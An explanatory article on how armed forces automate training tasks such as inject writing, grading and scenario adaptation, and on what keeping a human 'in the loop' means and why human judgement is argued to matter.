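# Human-in-the-loop design in automated military training and the place of human judgement

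## How military training is run and which parts are being automated

Military training ranges from one soldier's marksmanship practice to exercises in which thousands of staff officers rehearse the defence of a continent. Somebody has to write the scenario, play the enemy, observe and grade the trainees, and lead the discussion afterwards, and trainees never see much of this work. Armed forces have used software for parts of it for decades, and since about 2023 they have also begun to automate jobs that consist mostly of writing and interpretation. They usually require a person to stay "in the loop", meaning that the machine's output takes effect only after a person has acted on it.

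### One exercise from start to finish

Training begins when a commander chooses what to practise. According to *FM 7-0, Training* (2021), the U.S. Army's main manual on the subject, units can rarely be fully trained in everything at once. The commander therefore picks the tasks that matter most for the mission and sets training objectives, which describe what an event should achieve. The rest is fairly simple in a small unit, where sergeants and other noncommissioned officers instruct soldiers and crews, and evaluators check performance against a published standard. In one of the manual's examples, evaluators make an artillery battery's firing task progressively harder. They remove the platoon leader, then cut the digital fire control so that the platoon must compute firing data by hand, then add enemy artillery.

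Large exercises need far more people to run them. In summer 2026 the Royal Navy let a journalist into Virtual Warrior, an annual exercise, for the first time. UK Defence Journal reported around 240 participants, roughly half of them in the headquarters under training and the other half delivering the training. The exercise tested whether Headquarters Commando Force could command a joint task force in war. A team of veterans working for the company Inzpire, known as the white force, wrote the scenario, in which a crisis in northern Norway escalates towards open conflict. They also shaped the injects, which are events or messages that staff feed into an exercise to make trainees respond, such as a casualty report, an engineering defect or a fabricated news article. NATO planners keep their injects in a long script called the Main Events List/Main Incidents List.

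Once play begins, the staff of the exercise control group run the exercise from behind the scenes, feed it events and rule on outcomes. The opposing force, the people or software that play the enemy, can be real troops in the field, a cell of officers or a simulation. At Virtual Warrior, some role-players act as the superior headquarters, which issues orders and demands updates, while others play the subordinate ships, aircraft and commando units and answer the radio in character. Every morning at half past nine, the key staff meet to decide which events the trainees' headquarters will face that day, using reports from trusted agents who sit among the trainees. One night they repositioned the forces on the chart to skip days of sailing, and in the morning they told the headquarters that it had less fuel and ammunition.

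Decisions like that one call for judgement in a fairly strict sense. No rule set in advance determines how hard a day should be for a tired staff, so someone has to weigh the circumstances and be able to give reasons for the decision.

The next stage is observation and grading, where the U.S. Army distinguishes evaluation from assessment. Trained evaluators carry out the evaluation by observing performance against a standard. Only commanders may then make the assessment, which is a decision on whether the unit is trained, practised or untrained in a task. The evaluators' scores carry the most weight, but the commander should not base the rating on them alone. At Virtual Warrior, a team of five officers measures the headquarters against objectives the team has agreed with its operational commander, and there is no pass or fail.

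Then everyone joins the after-action review, where a facilitator leads a structured discussion of what was supposed to happen, what did happen and why, what was right or wrong about it, and how to do the task next time. In a formal review, the opposing force's commander explains the enemy plan. The facilitator asks open questions and, under U.S. Army rules, does not tell soldiers what was good or bad, because they are supposed to work that out themselves. The U.S. Army's *TMD publishes training circular to augment FM and ADP 7-0* (2025), an announcement of newer guidance on these reviews, lists the follow-up: immediate retraining where necessary, changes to the unit's standing procedures, and lessons to share with others. The lessons also inform the next plan. In the Royal Navy's case, the same headquarters works through the same storyline again later in the year in Strike Warrior, a live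 exercise at sea.

Exercises use three kinds of training, which planners often combine. In live training, people operate real equipment in the field. In virtual training, people operate simulators. In constructive training, people, usually a commander and staff, direct simulated units that operate simulated equipment. Some trainers call virtual training "human-in-the-loop training", by which they mean only that a person is at the controls, whether or not anyone approves a machine's output.

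### From scripted enemies to language models

Software took over the most mechanical of these jobs first. Constructive exercises have long relied on computer-generated forces, which are simulated vehicles and units that move and shoot by scripted rules while human operators give them orders. Virtual Warrior still works roughly this way. The MASA Sword program generates the battlespace across more than a hundred terminals, and operators speak for the units.

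An adaptive instructional system assesses a learner and adjusts the teaching without an instructor. Jensen, Presnell and colleagues built one for West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy, and describe it in *Generalizing Automated Assessment of Small Unit Tactical Decision Making* (2013). Cadets there played a tactical game for fifteen to twenty minutes, then the instructor replayed a few of their games and discussed them with the class. Cadets whose games were not replayed learned from their classmates' mistakes but heard little about their own.

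The added tutor looks for conditions that signal good or bad practice. It checks, for example, whether a machine-gun section is too far from the platoon leader to control and whether the two sections can cover each other. It does not compare a cadet's moves with an ideal solution, since a tactical problem seldom has one. Developers can change each check's thresholds from one scenario to another, and the tutor gives some feedback during play. Jensen and colleagues wanted the mixture of checks to approximate what an instructor would raise in an after-action review. They concede that human instructors will always notice subtleties that such software misses, but they think it can handle the basic questions of which principle applies and what follows from ignoring it.

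Tutors of this kind are expensive because each new game or subject tends to need its own rules. In response, U.S. Army researchers have been developing open-source software called the Generalized Intelligent Framework for Tutoring (GIFT) since about 2012. GIFT separates the parts of a tutor that developers can reuse, such as the learner's record and the selection of a teaching tactic, from those specific to one subject or simulator.

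Automated performance measurement grew out of the same infrastructure. Simulators and instrumented ranges log positions, shots and timings, and software turns the logs into measures that an evaluator or facilitator can use. *Updating the After-Action Review* (Bourke, 2025) describes one such data tool at a U.S. Army training centre in the Pacific.

Older methods script forces to advance and return fire, or apply rules about details such as machine-gun spacing. Language models can automate written work that these methods cannot, such as drafting a minister's angry message or a plausible newspaper report, or summarising forty pages of observers' notes. Current automation therefore affects the exercise control group and the white force as well as the simulator room.

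### Why armed forces automate

The most obvious reason for automation is a shortage of people. *NATO Wants More AI to Streamline Training, Simulation* (Magnuson, 2026) reports the views of Major General Ruprecht von Butler, commander of NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, which directs the alliance's largest exercises. Assessing an exercise such as Steadfast Deterrence takes 200 to 250 people, and von Butler believes that AI could reduce that to 20 or 30. His superiors have told him to cut staff numbers significantly, and he told industry that he would not buy a product that needed another hundred people to run it.

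In the same talk he said that war remains an art and that assessment still requires human judgement. That position is barely compatible with the cut he hoped for, which has not been demonstrated. Each remaining assessor would cover what eight to twelve people cover now, and the quality of the judgement would depend on how much of the material that person could examine.

The other bottleneck is writing the events and incidents for an exercise, which NATO Allied Command Transformation, the alliance's command for modernising its forces, counts among the most labour-intensive parts of exercise design. Virtual Warrior would normally take two years to plan. The Royal Navy and its contractors planned it in about nine months, which the exercise staff attribute to having a dedicated team with no other duties. Preparation is therefore slow partly because of staffing, and software is not the only way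 to speed it up.

Uneven feedback is a different kind of reason to automate because the trainee stands to benefit directly. At West Point, Jensen and colleagues were adding individual feedback where cadets had received very little, at a time when budget cuts were also reducing the number of instructors. Automation is much easier to justify when compared with that baseline than with good human teaching.

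### What was in use in 2025 and 2026

Most of the automation that armed forces routinely use is the older kind. The Royal Navy's new simulation service reached its initial operating milestone with Virtual Warrior, and it still needed about a hundred people to train about a hundred others. The use of language models in training is much less settled.

NATO's use of AI in exercises is somewhere between trial and regular service. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *Joint Warfare Centre Advances AI in NATO Training and Exercises* (2026) describes how the centre is integrating Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled command and control platform, into its planning and delivery of exercises. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *AI in Audacious Training* (2026) gives the fullest account of the training tools on that platform. One tool drafts a storyline and a first set of injects, which planners then edit.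 Another proposes enemy actions to the opposing force cell during play. In May 2026, operational testing of both was still the immediate priority. A small team had also tried an AI agent at the exercise Loyal Leda 2026, giving it reference documents so it could help generate events in the unscripted phase. NATO's Joint Force Training Centre plans to use the system for content in the 2027 edition. Von Butler, whose staff used AI to help organise Steadfast Deterrence, called its use there "still at a baby stage".

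NATO Allied Command Transformation has published a list of possible measures but no results. The measures are the time needed to build the script, the number of versions planners can produce, the speed of response during play, the workload of control staff and the rate of reuse. Experts will also review the quality of the events and the credibility of the enemy. The list is sensible for a staff tool, but it does not cover whether trainees learn more.

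Other uses are experiments. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes the centre's first AI-enabled wargame, held in November 2025 to test whether teams of people and AI were workable. At the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College, students and instructors built an AI-enabled wargame in a little over a week. *More than a buzzword*, an article from DVIDS, the U.S. military's public-affairs service, reports that 32 students played nine turns in a day, compared with the usual two or so in a dice-driven game. They first had two hours of instruction, which included how to override the AI's outputs. The article credits the game with deepening understanding of doctrine, but the number of turns measures pace, and students can play more turns without exercising better judgement. Corson and Kuemmerlein (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe how U.S. Army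 instructors have also used AI tools to design Operation Sluss-Tiller, the final exercise of the Civil Affairs course.

Vendors promise further automation. In 2025 the trade magazine MS&T interviewed executives from two of them. Calian described an assistant, built into a tool for Canadian military trainers, that helps write events, injects and supporting documents. MAK, a simulation company, is working on a virtual instructor and smarter computer-generated forces, both partly to reduce the number of people an exercise needs. Its chief technology officer said that technology developed with the U.S. Marine Corps could "eventually replace instructors" in live exercises. He also said that adoption in the field was at a very early stage and that most of the money was still going to research.

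### Whose judgement?

NATO Allied Command Transformation wants to automate where it adds value while preserving "the professional judgement of exercise staff", and it stresses that people keep ownership of the exercise design. *From the Analogue Warrior to the Algorithmic Strategist* (Karabelias, Zafeiris and Chontos, 2025), a policy analysis that draws on existing literature, applies the principle more broadly. It argues that human judgement and responsibility should stay in place at every stage, and that AI should help people make critical decisions rather than replace them.

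Delaporte (2026), in *Training as the Key Proving Ground for AI Enablement*, uses almost the same words about a different user, the section leader or staff officer who asks a language model for courses of action during training. She warns that less experienced users may come to depend on the model, and she wants teaching that keeps such tools as "aids to judgment rather than substitutes for decision-making".

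An instructor's review of software output can preserve the instructor's judgement without giving trainees a chance to exercise their own. When a planner edits and approves a machine-drafted inject, the trainees still have to work out their response. But if software gives a platoon a finished list of its mistakes, the soldiers skip the part of the after-action review in which they were supposed to identify those mistakes themselves, even if the list is accurate and an instructor has checked every line. A principle that keeps a person in the loop therefore has to specify which person, and whether it is meant to protect the instructor's judgement or the trainees'.

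## What it means for a person to be in the loop of a training system

Engineers, trainers and lawyers do not all mean the same thing by "human in the loop". In a fighter simulator, the phrase could refer to the student in the cockpit, the experts whose grades for past flights were used to train a grading model, or the instructor who must approve the model's grade before it counts. When armed forces promise to keep a person in the loop of automated training, they mean the instructor.

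### Three uses of the phrase

When simulation specialists refer to the human in the loop, they usually mean the student. Under the U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) modelling and simulation glossary, a simulation has a human in the loop if people control it directly or fill a key support function. ACM SIGSIM's *Human-in-the-Loop Modeling and Simulation*, a web page from a computing society's simulation group, uses the phrase as another name for simulation-based training. By this usage, nearly every simulator session has a human in the loop.

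In machine learning, the people in the loop supply the examples or preferences from which a model learns. Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, an essay for a NATO air power centre, propose training strike-planning software this way. Experts would see two computer-generated plans at a time, choose the better one and explain why. Designers of training systems use similar methods. Van Oijen, in *Augmented Intelligence for Instructional Systems in Simulation-based Training*, a paper from the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, cites work in which experts' preferences shaped models of fighter-pilot behaviour that can then help to assess students. Those experts influence every grade the model later produces, but they cannot stop an individual grade and may never hear of the student who received it.

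As a design principle, having a human in the loop means that a person has authority over the machine's output and can refuse, change or approve it before it affects trainees. Writers easily shift between this meaning and others. Cowen and Williams begin with a user who can start and stop an automated weapon system, but a few pages later their human in the loop is an expert who labels data. The practical test for a buyer or commander is what the person in the loop can prevent.

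### In, on and out of the loop

The best-known definitions come from the debate about autonomous weapons. In its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch sorted robotic weapons by the operator's role. A robot with a human in the loop can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. A robot with a human on the loop acts under the oversight of an operator who can override it, and one with a human out of the loop acts without any human input or interaction.

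The distinction carries over easily to training. Suppose software drafts a casualty report as an inject for a headquarters exercise. If the report reaches the trainees only after a member of the exercise control group sends it, that person is in the loop. If the software sends the report at ten o'clock unless someone stops it, the person is on the loop. If it sends reports that nobody reviews or can stop individually, the staff are out of the loop, even if they switched the software on.

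Other definitions are looser. In *The End of the Loop*, a legal article on the U.S. military's use of AI, DiNapoli (2026) observes that "in the loop" generally conveys a degree of direct human involvement. That may accurately describe how people use the phrase, but involvement is a weak requirement, because even an instructor who sets up a session and then leaves was involved in it. The requirement for a human command is stricter and easier to check, since one only has to see whether the output waits for a person.

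The term "on the loop" is more confusing because its definitions conflict. Cowen and Williams say a user in the loop has complete control to start or stop the automation, while a user on the loop controls only how it plans. Under the Human Rights Watch definitions, a person on the loop can stop a machine that is already acting. A contract that promised "human-on-the-loop" exercise software could therefore give the staff either a working override or only settings for how the software plans.

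Human Rights Watch classes a weapon as fully autonomous even when a human watches it, if the supervision is so limited that the human is effectively out of the loop.

### Consent and exception

Designers of automated systems describe much the same choice as one between management by consent and management by exception. Under management by consent, the machine proposes an action and waits for a person to approve it, while under management by exception it goes ahead and the person steps in only when something seems wrong.

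The engineer Thomas Sheridan drew up a ten-step scale of automation, which Dekker and Woods reproduce in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999). At the bottom the machine offers no help, and further up it offers a full set of options, then a few, then one. At step five it carries out its suggestion if the supervisor approves. At step six it gives the supervisor a limited time to veto before it acts. From step seven it acts first and informs the supervisor afterwards, if at all, and at step ten it ignores the supervisor. The boundary lies between steps five and six, because if a tired instructor does nothing, the machine's choice has no effect on the trainees at step five but takes effect at step six.

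Air traffic planners in the 1990s wanted management by exception because it saves attention. They hoped to let aircraft choose their own routes while controllers dealt only with trouble. Dekker and Woods briefed working controllers, pilots and dispatchers on the rules of the future system and gave them invented incidents to resolve together, such as a communications failure or a loss of cabin pressure. Stepping in early was attractive to the controllers, but it added to their workload and was hard to justify when it slowed traffic. Stepping in late meant taking over a situation that was already deteriorating. Software that flags trouble did not solve the problem, because it needs a fixed threshold, which Dekker and Woods concluded designers typically set too early or too late.

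The research was on controllers, who can usually tolerate fewer mistakes than instructors can, but instructors seem to face a similar timing problem. If an instructor interrupts at the first error, the trainees lose the chance to notice it and recover, but if the instructor waits, the error may spoil the rest of the scenario.

Dekker and Woods also distinguish an anomaly from an exception. An anomaly is a departure from what the process should be doing. An exception is a judgement that the people or systems in charge are not handling the situation well, or soon will not be. Software can detect that a student pilot has drifted off heading. Before speaking, the instructor needs to know whether the student has noticed the drift and is about to correct it, which is much harder to tell from the data.

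Cowen and Williams recommend management by consent where time allows, because it keeps operators engaged and so guards against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence. They exempt situations that leave almost no time to respond, as with hypersonic weapons. This exemption is harder to justify in training, since an instructor can freeze a simulator. Freezing an exercise with hundreds of participants is much more disruptive, so the case for management by exception is stronger in large exercises than in a lesson with one student.

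### The training loop and the operational loop

All of this applies to two loops. In the training loop, an instructor or exercise controller has authority over a tool that writes, plays, measures or grades. In the operational loop, an operator has authority over a weapon or a decision aid, and training may be meant to prepare people for that role. DoD Directive 3000.09, the U.S. policy on autonomy in weapons, covers the operational loop.

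Designers can set the two loops independently. An air-defence crew might practise approving every engagement by hand in a lesson that software runs without an instructor. Or instructors might approve every inject in an exercise where the crew supervises a defence system that fires by itself. "The human stays in the loop" would be true of both arrangements, but it would refer to the crew's control of the weapons in the first and the instructors' control of the training in the second.

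Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, an essay published by the U.S. National Defense University, describe how the operator's position changes as the machine does more:

| Type of system | What the machine does | Where the operator's authority lies |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Gathers data, finds patterns, makes recommendations | Decides directly |
| Advisory | Ranks options and shapes courses of action | Decides, while relying on the machine |
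| Supervisory autonomy | Carries out limited tasks | Watches and can intervene |
| Conditional autonomy | Selects and acts within set missions | Design and authorisation beforehand |
| High autonomy | Adapts and directs itself | No oversight at the moment of action |

Annett and Giordano locate a problem early in this progression, with advisory systems. An advisory system leaves every decision to the operator, but it has already ranked the choices and framed the situation. They report that early decision aids for intelligence and surveillance narrowed the options people perceived before any human review began, but they give no figures for the size of the effect.

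Kim and Hutto (2025), at the Georgia Tech Research Institute, argue for building ideas about human-AI teaming into the simulations used for live, virtual and constructive training. They want operators to learn to question AI systems. For that, an instructor has to be able to make the simulated aid give a poor recommendation and see whether the trainees catch it. As simulations adopt these ideas, the loops will increasingly share software, as they already do on NATO's Maven Smart System.

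Good control of one loop does not guarantee good control of the other. Suppose an instructor checks every score by hand, but the scores reward operators for approving recommendations quickly. The instructor is fully in the training loop, yet the operators are learning to approve recommendations without checking them. That would be negative training, which teaches habits that are wrong in real operations.

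### Which parts of the work the machine does

A single label for a whole system is often too coarse, because a person may be in the loop for one job and out of it for another. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. A designer can automate each one to a different degree, from not at all to completely.

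Partly automated rifle ranges can differ in whether the instructor depends on the machine for evidence. On one range, the instructor decides what the soldier should change and explains it, but relies on sensors to record every shot and software to work out the pattern of errors. On another, a machine raises targets in a programmed order while the instructor watches the soldier and judges the shooting by eye.

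Parasuraman and colleagues wanted their model to give designers an objective basis for choosing what to automate and how much of it to automate. They warned that automation changes human work as well as replacing some of it. An instructor who no longer records shots, for instance, has to know when a sensor is faulty.

Researchers dispute whether the model can predict how well people will perform. Jamieson and Skraaning report that human-factors models of this kind had little value in predicting the results of twenty years of realistic simulator studies of complex process control. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends the approach he helped to create and argues that simpler or more elaborate versions can meet some of the criticisms of its use in design. Sheridan was surprised at how seriously people had taken his published levels. The four functions are still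 a good way to describe who does what, but we cannot tell from them whether a given division of labour will make instructors better or worse at their jobs.

### Five levels of support for an instructor

Van Oijen similarly divides the instructor's cycle of work in simulation-based training into five parts, which he calls levels of machine support: activity perception, performance measurement, performance assessment, instructional planning and adaptation. The word "level" is slightly misleading, since these are successive jobs, and a machine can do one without the others. For example, a scenario generator works at the fifth level even if an instructor does all the observing and grading unaided.

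He illustrates the scheme with a fighter pilot who trains for particular skills through whole missions or single engagements, but he doesn't specify the details. Wray (2017), in *Learner-Aware Constructive Entities for Scalable Adaptive, Personalized Training*, a set of slides on work for the U.S. Navy, describes an exercise that supplies such details. An instructor wants two fighters to meet two groups of enemy aircraft, one shortly after the other. If the fighters take too long over the first group, the second closes in and they face four opponents at once, which is not the lesson the instructor planned.

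At the level of activity perception, software turns the simulator's stream of positions and headings into events a pilot would recognise, such as "intercept of the first group begun". The instructor can quickly see which task the pilot is on, and still decides what to watch and how to interpret it. But an instructor who relies on the labels no longer watches some of the flying. If the software classes a deliberate delay as the start of another task, only someone who looks at the manoeuvre itself can see the mistake.

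Performance measurement adds numbers, such as how long the first intercept took and how near the second group came. Van Oijen expects instructors to combine these with their own impressions in an overall assessment. Instructors no longer time and estimate by eye, but this is seldom a loss. It is a greater loss when something important goes unmeasured because nobody thought to measure it. For example, a pilot's reason for breaking off an attack may be the most important part of the exercise, and the metrics may not include it.

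Performance assessment compares the numbers with a standard, which can be a threshold or a model of how an expert would fly. The software might now report that the first intercept was too slow. The instructor then decides whether the standard suits the case, since the pilot may have been slow because of a sensible check, and whether the result should go into the pilot's record. The instructor no longer makes the comparison and may not see it, so "below standard" on a screen could mean two seconds or two minutes. Van Oijen cites a 2010 study by Stevens-Adams and colleagues in which software compared air engagements with examples of good and bad performance, and its assessments closely matched a human grader's. This is encouraging for routine cases, although agreement with a grader does not show that the grader was right.

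Instructional planning is the choice of what to do next. The software could recommend flying the same exercise with the second group farther away, giving the pilot a hint, or moving on to another task. The instructor treats the recommendation as advice and decides whether, when and how to change the training. The screen does not show the alternatives that the software discarded, so the narrowing that Annett and Giordano describe for operators can also happen to instructors.

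Finally, adaptation carries out the plan. The software builds a new scenario, changes how the virtual enemy behaves or gives the pilot feedback directly. In Wray's exercise, it would turn the second group away until the first fight was over. With suitable controls, the instructor can still decide whether to make the change. Instructors who steered the enemy by hand knew exactly what the pilot had faced, but when the software makes the changes, they have to find out from a display or a log. If the software does all five jobs, van Oijen places the instructor out of the loop and calls the result an adaptive instructional system. He considers such systems still rare in complex fields like military training.

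People exercise much of the judgement in this arrangement before anyone flies. Van Oijen starts from the training objectives, which determine the tasks that matter. Each task needs a performance standard, the standard needs metrics, and the metrics need data that the simulator can supply. He wants instructional designers and engineers to settle these questions together. Whoever settles them also limits what a later instructor can notice through the system. An instructor could approve every grade the system produces without having had any say in the criteria for good flying.

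### Cases that strain the definitions

Some software adjusts difficulty within seconds. Van Oijen cites research on games in which the computer opponent's behaviour changes in real time to match the player's measured skill. No instructor could approve each change at that speed, but an instructor who can see the changes and freeze them is on the loop. If the changes are invisible, nobody can review or stop any particular one, even if a button can end the whole session.

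Instructors can set limits beforehand, such as a maximum number of enemy aircraft. Annett and Giordano would accept this as meaningful involvement, because their definition includes authority over a system's design. The authority is real, but it covers only the range of difficulty, and the software still determines what the trainee faces at a given moment. That may be adequate for low-stakes practice.

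People who have the power to intervene may also not know how to use it. Dekker and Woods describe a 1976 report on newly automated steel plants, where supervisors could see little of the automatic process and were unsure how their own actions would interfere with its corrections. The supervisors frequently let problems grow. An instructor who makes an exercise easier while the software is making it harder could be in much the same position.

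Dashboards pose a subtler problem. An instructor who must sign every grade before it counts is by definition in the loop, even if the instructor sees only a page of scores. This closely resembles an arrangement that the management theorist Frederick Taylor recommended in 1911, in which an assistant goes through condensed reports and marks the exceptions, good and bad, before the manager reads them. Here, software does the assistant's job. Dekker and Woods cite research in which effective supervisors actively looked for information instead of waiting for reports. An instructor with a dashboard can do the same only if the system makes the recording of the session easy to open and the timetable leaves time to review it.

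"In the loop" means that a person acts before the effect occurs. That person may still not know enough to refuse, and whether they do is a question about meaningful human control.

Van Oijen remarks in a footnote that trainees can also fill the instructor's role themselves, which he calls self-guided training. If the software suggests an exercise and waits for the trainee to accept it, a person is in the loop in the strict sense. But trainees are still learning, so they are badly placed to recognise a misleading hint or a mistaken grade. If the software moves on to the next exercise without waiting, no one has authority over its choices. A simulation engineer would still call that session human-in-the-loop, because a human is flying.

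### A system that its users wanted less autonomous

Wray's two enemy groups come from a problem that his company, Soar Technology, was trying to solve in distributed simulation, where networked simulators share one virtual battle. Simulated aircraft can fly realistic tactics, but their programs don't include the purpose of the lesson. Operators therefore steer them by hand to keep the two engagements apart, which Wray estimates takes about one operator for every four to eight simulated units. Without that help, trainees may miss the intended practice or see the enemy behave unrealistically.

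The developers' first approach, Dynamic Tailoring, was largely autonomous. It kept a model of each trainee's proficiency and used it to determine when and how to change a scenario. Instructors entered their preferences in advance, such as how directly interventions should help the trainee, and the software worked within them without further instruction. In a different field, instructors could set up a scenario this way in about a day.

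Prospective users in tactical air training agreed that the prototype met a need, but they doubted that they would use it. It was complicated, and they could not readily tell what it would do or why. A simulation operator was normally present in this training, taking guidance from instructors, who sometimes changed their goals halfway through a session. The developers had assumed that the software would need to run the scenario by itself, but the users wanted it to make the operator's work easier. For example, an operator might set a minimum distance between two groups of aircraft and leave the software to maintain it.

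The team rebuilt almost the whole system as the Scenario Director. Operators gave it directives, small programs that override a simulated aircraft's normal behaviour or start an event. For example, a directive might launch enemy aircraft when the trainee reaches a certain place. Operators could pick directives from a library, fill in the values, apply them to a whole group and pause them with a single action. The developers wrote directives in the language already used to program the simulated aircraft, so operators could predict what a directive would do and how to recover if it went wrong. In the terms used above, the operator consents to each directive beforehand and is on the loop while it runs.

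The new version made less use of the trainee's skill level, required the user to specify exactly which intervention to make, and could change only the settings that the simulation exposed. Users thought the trade-off was worthwhile. By 2017 the Scenario Director had met its milestones for moving into an operational simulation, with deployment planned for 2018.

People may rely on automation too much, or they may fail to use it when it would help, which specialists call disuse. The redesign was a response to disuse, and the adoption of the new version suggests that it worked. The case provides much less evidence about over-reliance. The developers had not run sustained user tests on the first prototype, so users might have come to accept it as they grew familiar with it, and the developers had not yet measured the second version's long-term effect on performance. First impressions of whether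 a system is trustworthy do not always match how well people later perform with it. Operators may also stop checking a tool because they find it easy to understand.

The pressure for more autonomy also continued. Wray's slides describe a related system, the Training Executive Agent, which the developers had integrated into a Navy simulation. The slides claim a significant reduction in manual interventions and large, complex exercises "without any operators needed", but give no figures for either. An operator could still be on the loop with fewer interventions, but an exercise without operators has nobody in that role unless the instructor takes it over. The company, SoarTech, now advertises "tunable levels" of automated scenario generation, performance assessment and adaptive instruction on its *Scenario Director®* product page, so two units could buy the same product and give their instructors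 very different amounts of control.

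## The argument that machines should support human judgement and not replace it

How much control a unit should leave with its instructors depends on what they can contribute that software cannot. Armed forces usually say this is judgement, but much of instructors' daily work involves tasks other than judgement, and software already does some of those tasks well.

### Judgement, measurement, prediction and approval

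Suppose a lieutenant's platoon is defending a bridge in a simulator and withdraws eleven minutes before its orders allow. The time the simulator logs is a measurement, so everyone who reads the log properly gets the same number.

A formula can predict, without giving a reason, that the lieutenant has a 70 per cent chance of passing the next course. Comparing enough of these predictions with later results will show whether they are accurate.

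Judgement means weighing the particulars of a case to reach a conclusion that no preset rule settles, and being able to give reasons for it. An instructor uses it to decide whether a lieutenant's early withdrawal in an exercise was sound. The lieutenant had lost radio contact and had heard that enemy armour was crossing upstream, but withdrawing exposed the neighbouring platoon. The exercise log is not enough to settle the question, and the lieutenant will probably learn more from the instructor's reasons than from a mark.

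A result takes effect when someone approves it, as when an instructor signs an evaluation form. The instructor can sign after an hour's thought or without reading the form, so the signature shows who had authority but is very little evidence of whether anyone used judgement.

A school can turn a question of judgement into one of measurement by making a rule. If it counts any withdrawal without orders as a failure, it can grade the lieutenant from the log alone. But someone still has to judge whether the rule is a good one, and it will produce the wrong grade when the lieutenant was right to withdraw.

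### Five premises

Armed forces rarely set out their reasoning in full. The argument seems to need five premises:

1. Nobody can write down all of good performance as a standard in advance.
2. Experienced instructors reliably perceive the part that the standard leaves out.
3. An instructor and a machine together do better than either alone.
4. Someone must answer for the result.
5. Judgement that people do not exercise decays.

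The conclusion is that machines should support instructors' judgement and not replace it. The first three premises are about the quality of the result and depend on one another. A gap in the standard is a reason to keep instructors only if they can judge what the standard leaves out, and if they make a good machine's results worse, that counts against keeping them. The last two premises would give a reason to involve people even where the machine was more accurate.

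### Premise 1: the limits of a written standard

Van Oijen defends the first premise in the usual way, arguing that instructors know the task, the individual learners and ways of teaching them in more detail than developers can easily model, and that a machine may not always be able to quantify what counts as adequate performance.

The history of teaching software supports a version of this argument. Early programs showed prepared screens, called frames, and chose the next frame based on the learner's answer. Developers had to anticipate every state the learner might reach. According to a research note from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research centre, this proved impossible even for second-grade subtraction.

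But the developers responded by having the computer work out the learner's state during the lesson, and that possibility was a primary reason the U.S. Department of Defense paid for research on digital tutors. Software can also learn from graded examples without anyone writing a rule, as in the study of air engagements that van Oijen cites. The premise is therefore a good objection to checklists but a weaker one to machines in general.

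Some standards are also missing only because nobody has written them down. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes nurses in neonatal intensive care who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first could not explain how. Researchers questioned them closely about particular cases and found a set of cues, some of them new to the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs in adults. A follow-up study confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and led to a course that taught new nurses the early signs. Software could presumably check for at least some of the same signs.

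The premise is strongest where more detail would not settle the difficulty. Two competent instructors could agree on every fact about the bridge and still disagree about whether the lieutenant should have stayed, because they give different weight to the neighbouring platoon. A model trained on past grades would reproduce the weight that past graders gave to that platoon.

Kahneman and Klein list five conditions for replacing a person with an algorithm: confidence that it uses the right variables, a reliable and measurable criterion of success, a body of similar cases, enough benefit to justify the cost, and a low likelihood that changing conditions will make it obsolete. Rifle marksmanship meets all five fairly easily. Tactics against an enemy who adapts will often fail the last condition. Staff exercises like Virtual Warrior, which a navy runs once or twice a year with a new scenario, are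 unlikely to provide enough similar cases.

### Premise 2: when an instructor's eye deserves trust

Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgements go wrong, while Klein had studied people with impressively good intuitions, such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. Both accept that skilled intuition is a form of recognition. The commanders Klein studied usually thought of a single course of action, because the situation resembled others they knew. They imagined carrying it out and changed it only if they foresaw a problem.

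To develop this kind of recognition, people need an environment regular enough to offer valid cues, and a chance to learn those cues through long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. Their confidence is a poor guide to whether either condition is met.

Kahneman and Klein group warfare with poker as a very uncertain environment that still has valid cues, because the best moves reliably improve the chances of success. This supports the second premise. Feedback is the harder condition for instructors to meet. A gunnery instructor who notices a crew's mistake sees where the round lands within seconds, but an instructor who writes that a captain will command well under fire may never learn whether that was right. The same person can therefore be an expert at spotting crew mistakes but only be guessing about how a captain will command in combat. Kahneman and Klein call this mixture fractionated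 expertise and regard it as normal among professionals.

In 1955, Kahneman was a soldier in the Israel Defense Forces, assessing candidates for officer training through field tests, other observations and an interview. He felt strongly that he knew each candidate and could predict how they would do in training and eventually in combat. Statistics from the officer school showed that the assessments had negligible validity, yet he remained just as confident about each new candidate. He called this the illusion of validity. This is a single, old case, but it is relevant here because it involves soldiers assessing soldiers.

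Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he did not wash his hands between patients, so he infected them. An instructor who decides early that a trainee is weak, and then gives that trainee fewer chances to lead, could confirm the opinion in much the same way.

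The best-known evidence against expert judgement comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl. In 1954 he reviewed about twenty studies that compared forecasts by people, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas, for outcomes including academic success, relapse and violence. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only part of the information that the clinicians had. In 2000 Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 such studies, mostly from clinical psychology and medicine. According to Kahneman and Klein, the formulas did better in 63 of them, clinicians did better in 8, and there was no difference in 65.

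Inconsistency explains much of why formulas can outperform human judgement. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients from personality-test profiles, then fitted a formula to each clinician's diagnoses. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. They differed from the clinicians only in giving the same answer to the same profile every time.

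These results are about predictions and diagnoses that researchers could later check. They apply directly to an instructor who forecasts which trainees will pass, and a school that keeps good records should probably let a formula make that forecast. They apply less directly to an instructor's judgement of the lieutenant's withdrawal, because no later event shows whether that judgement was right. Inconsistency is still a problem there. An instructor who would praise the withdrawal on Monday and condemn it on Friday is not perceiving anything reliably, and a school could easily test for this by showing instructors the same recording twice.

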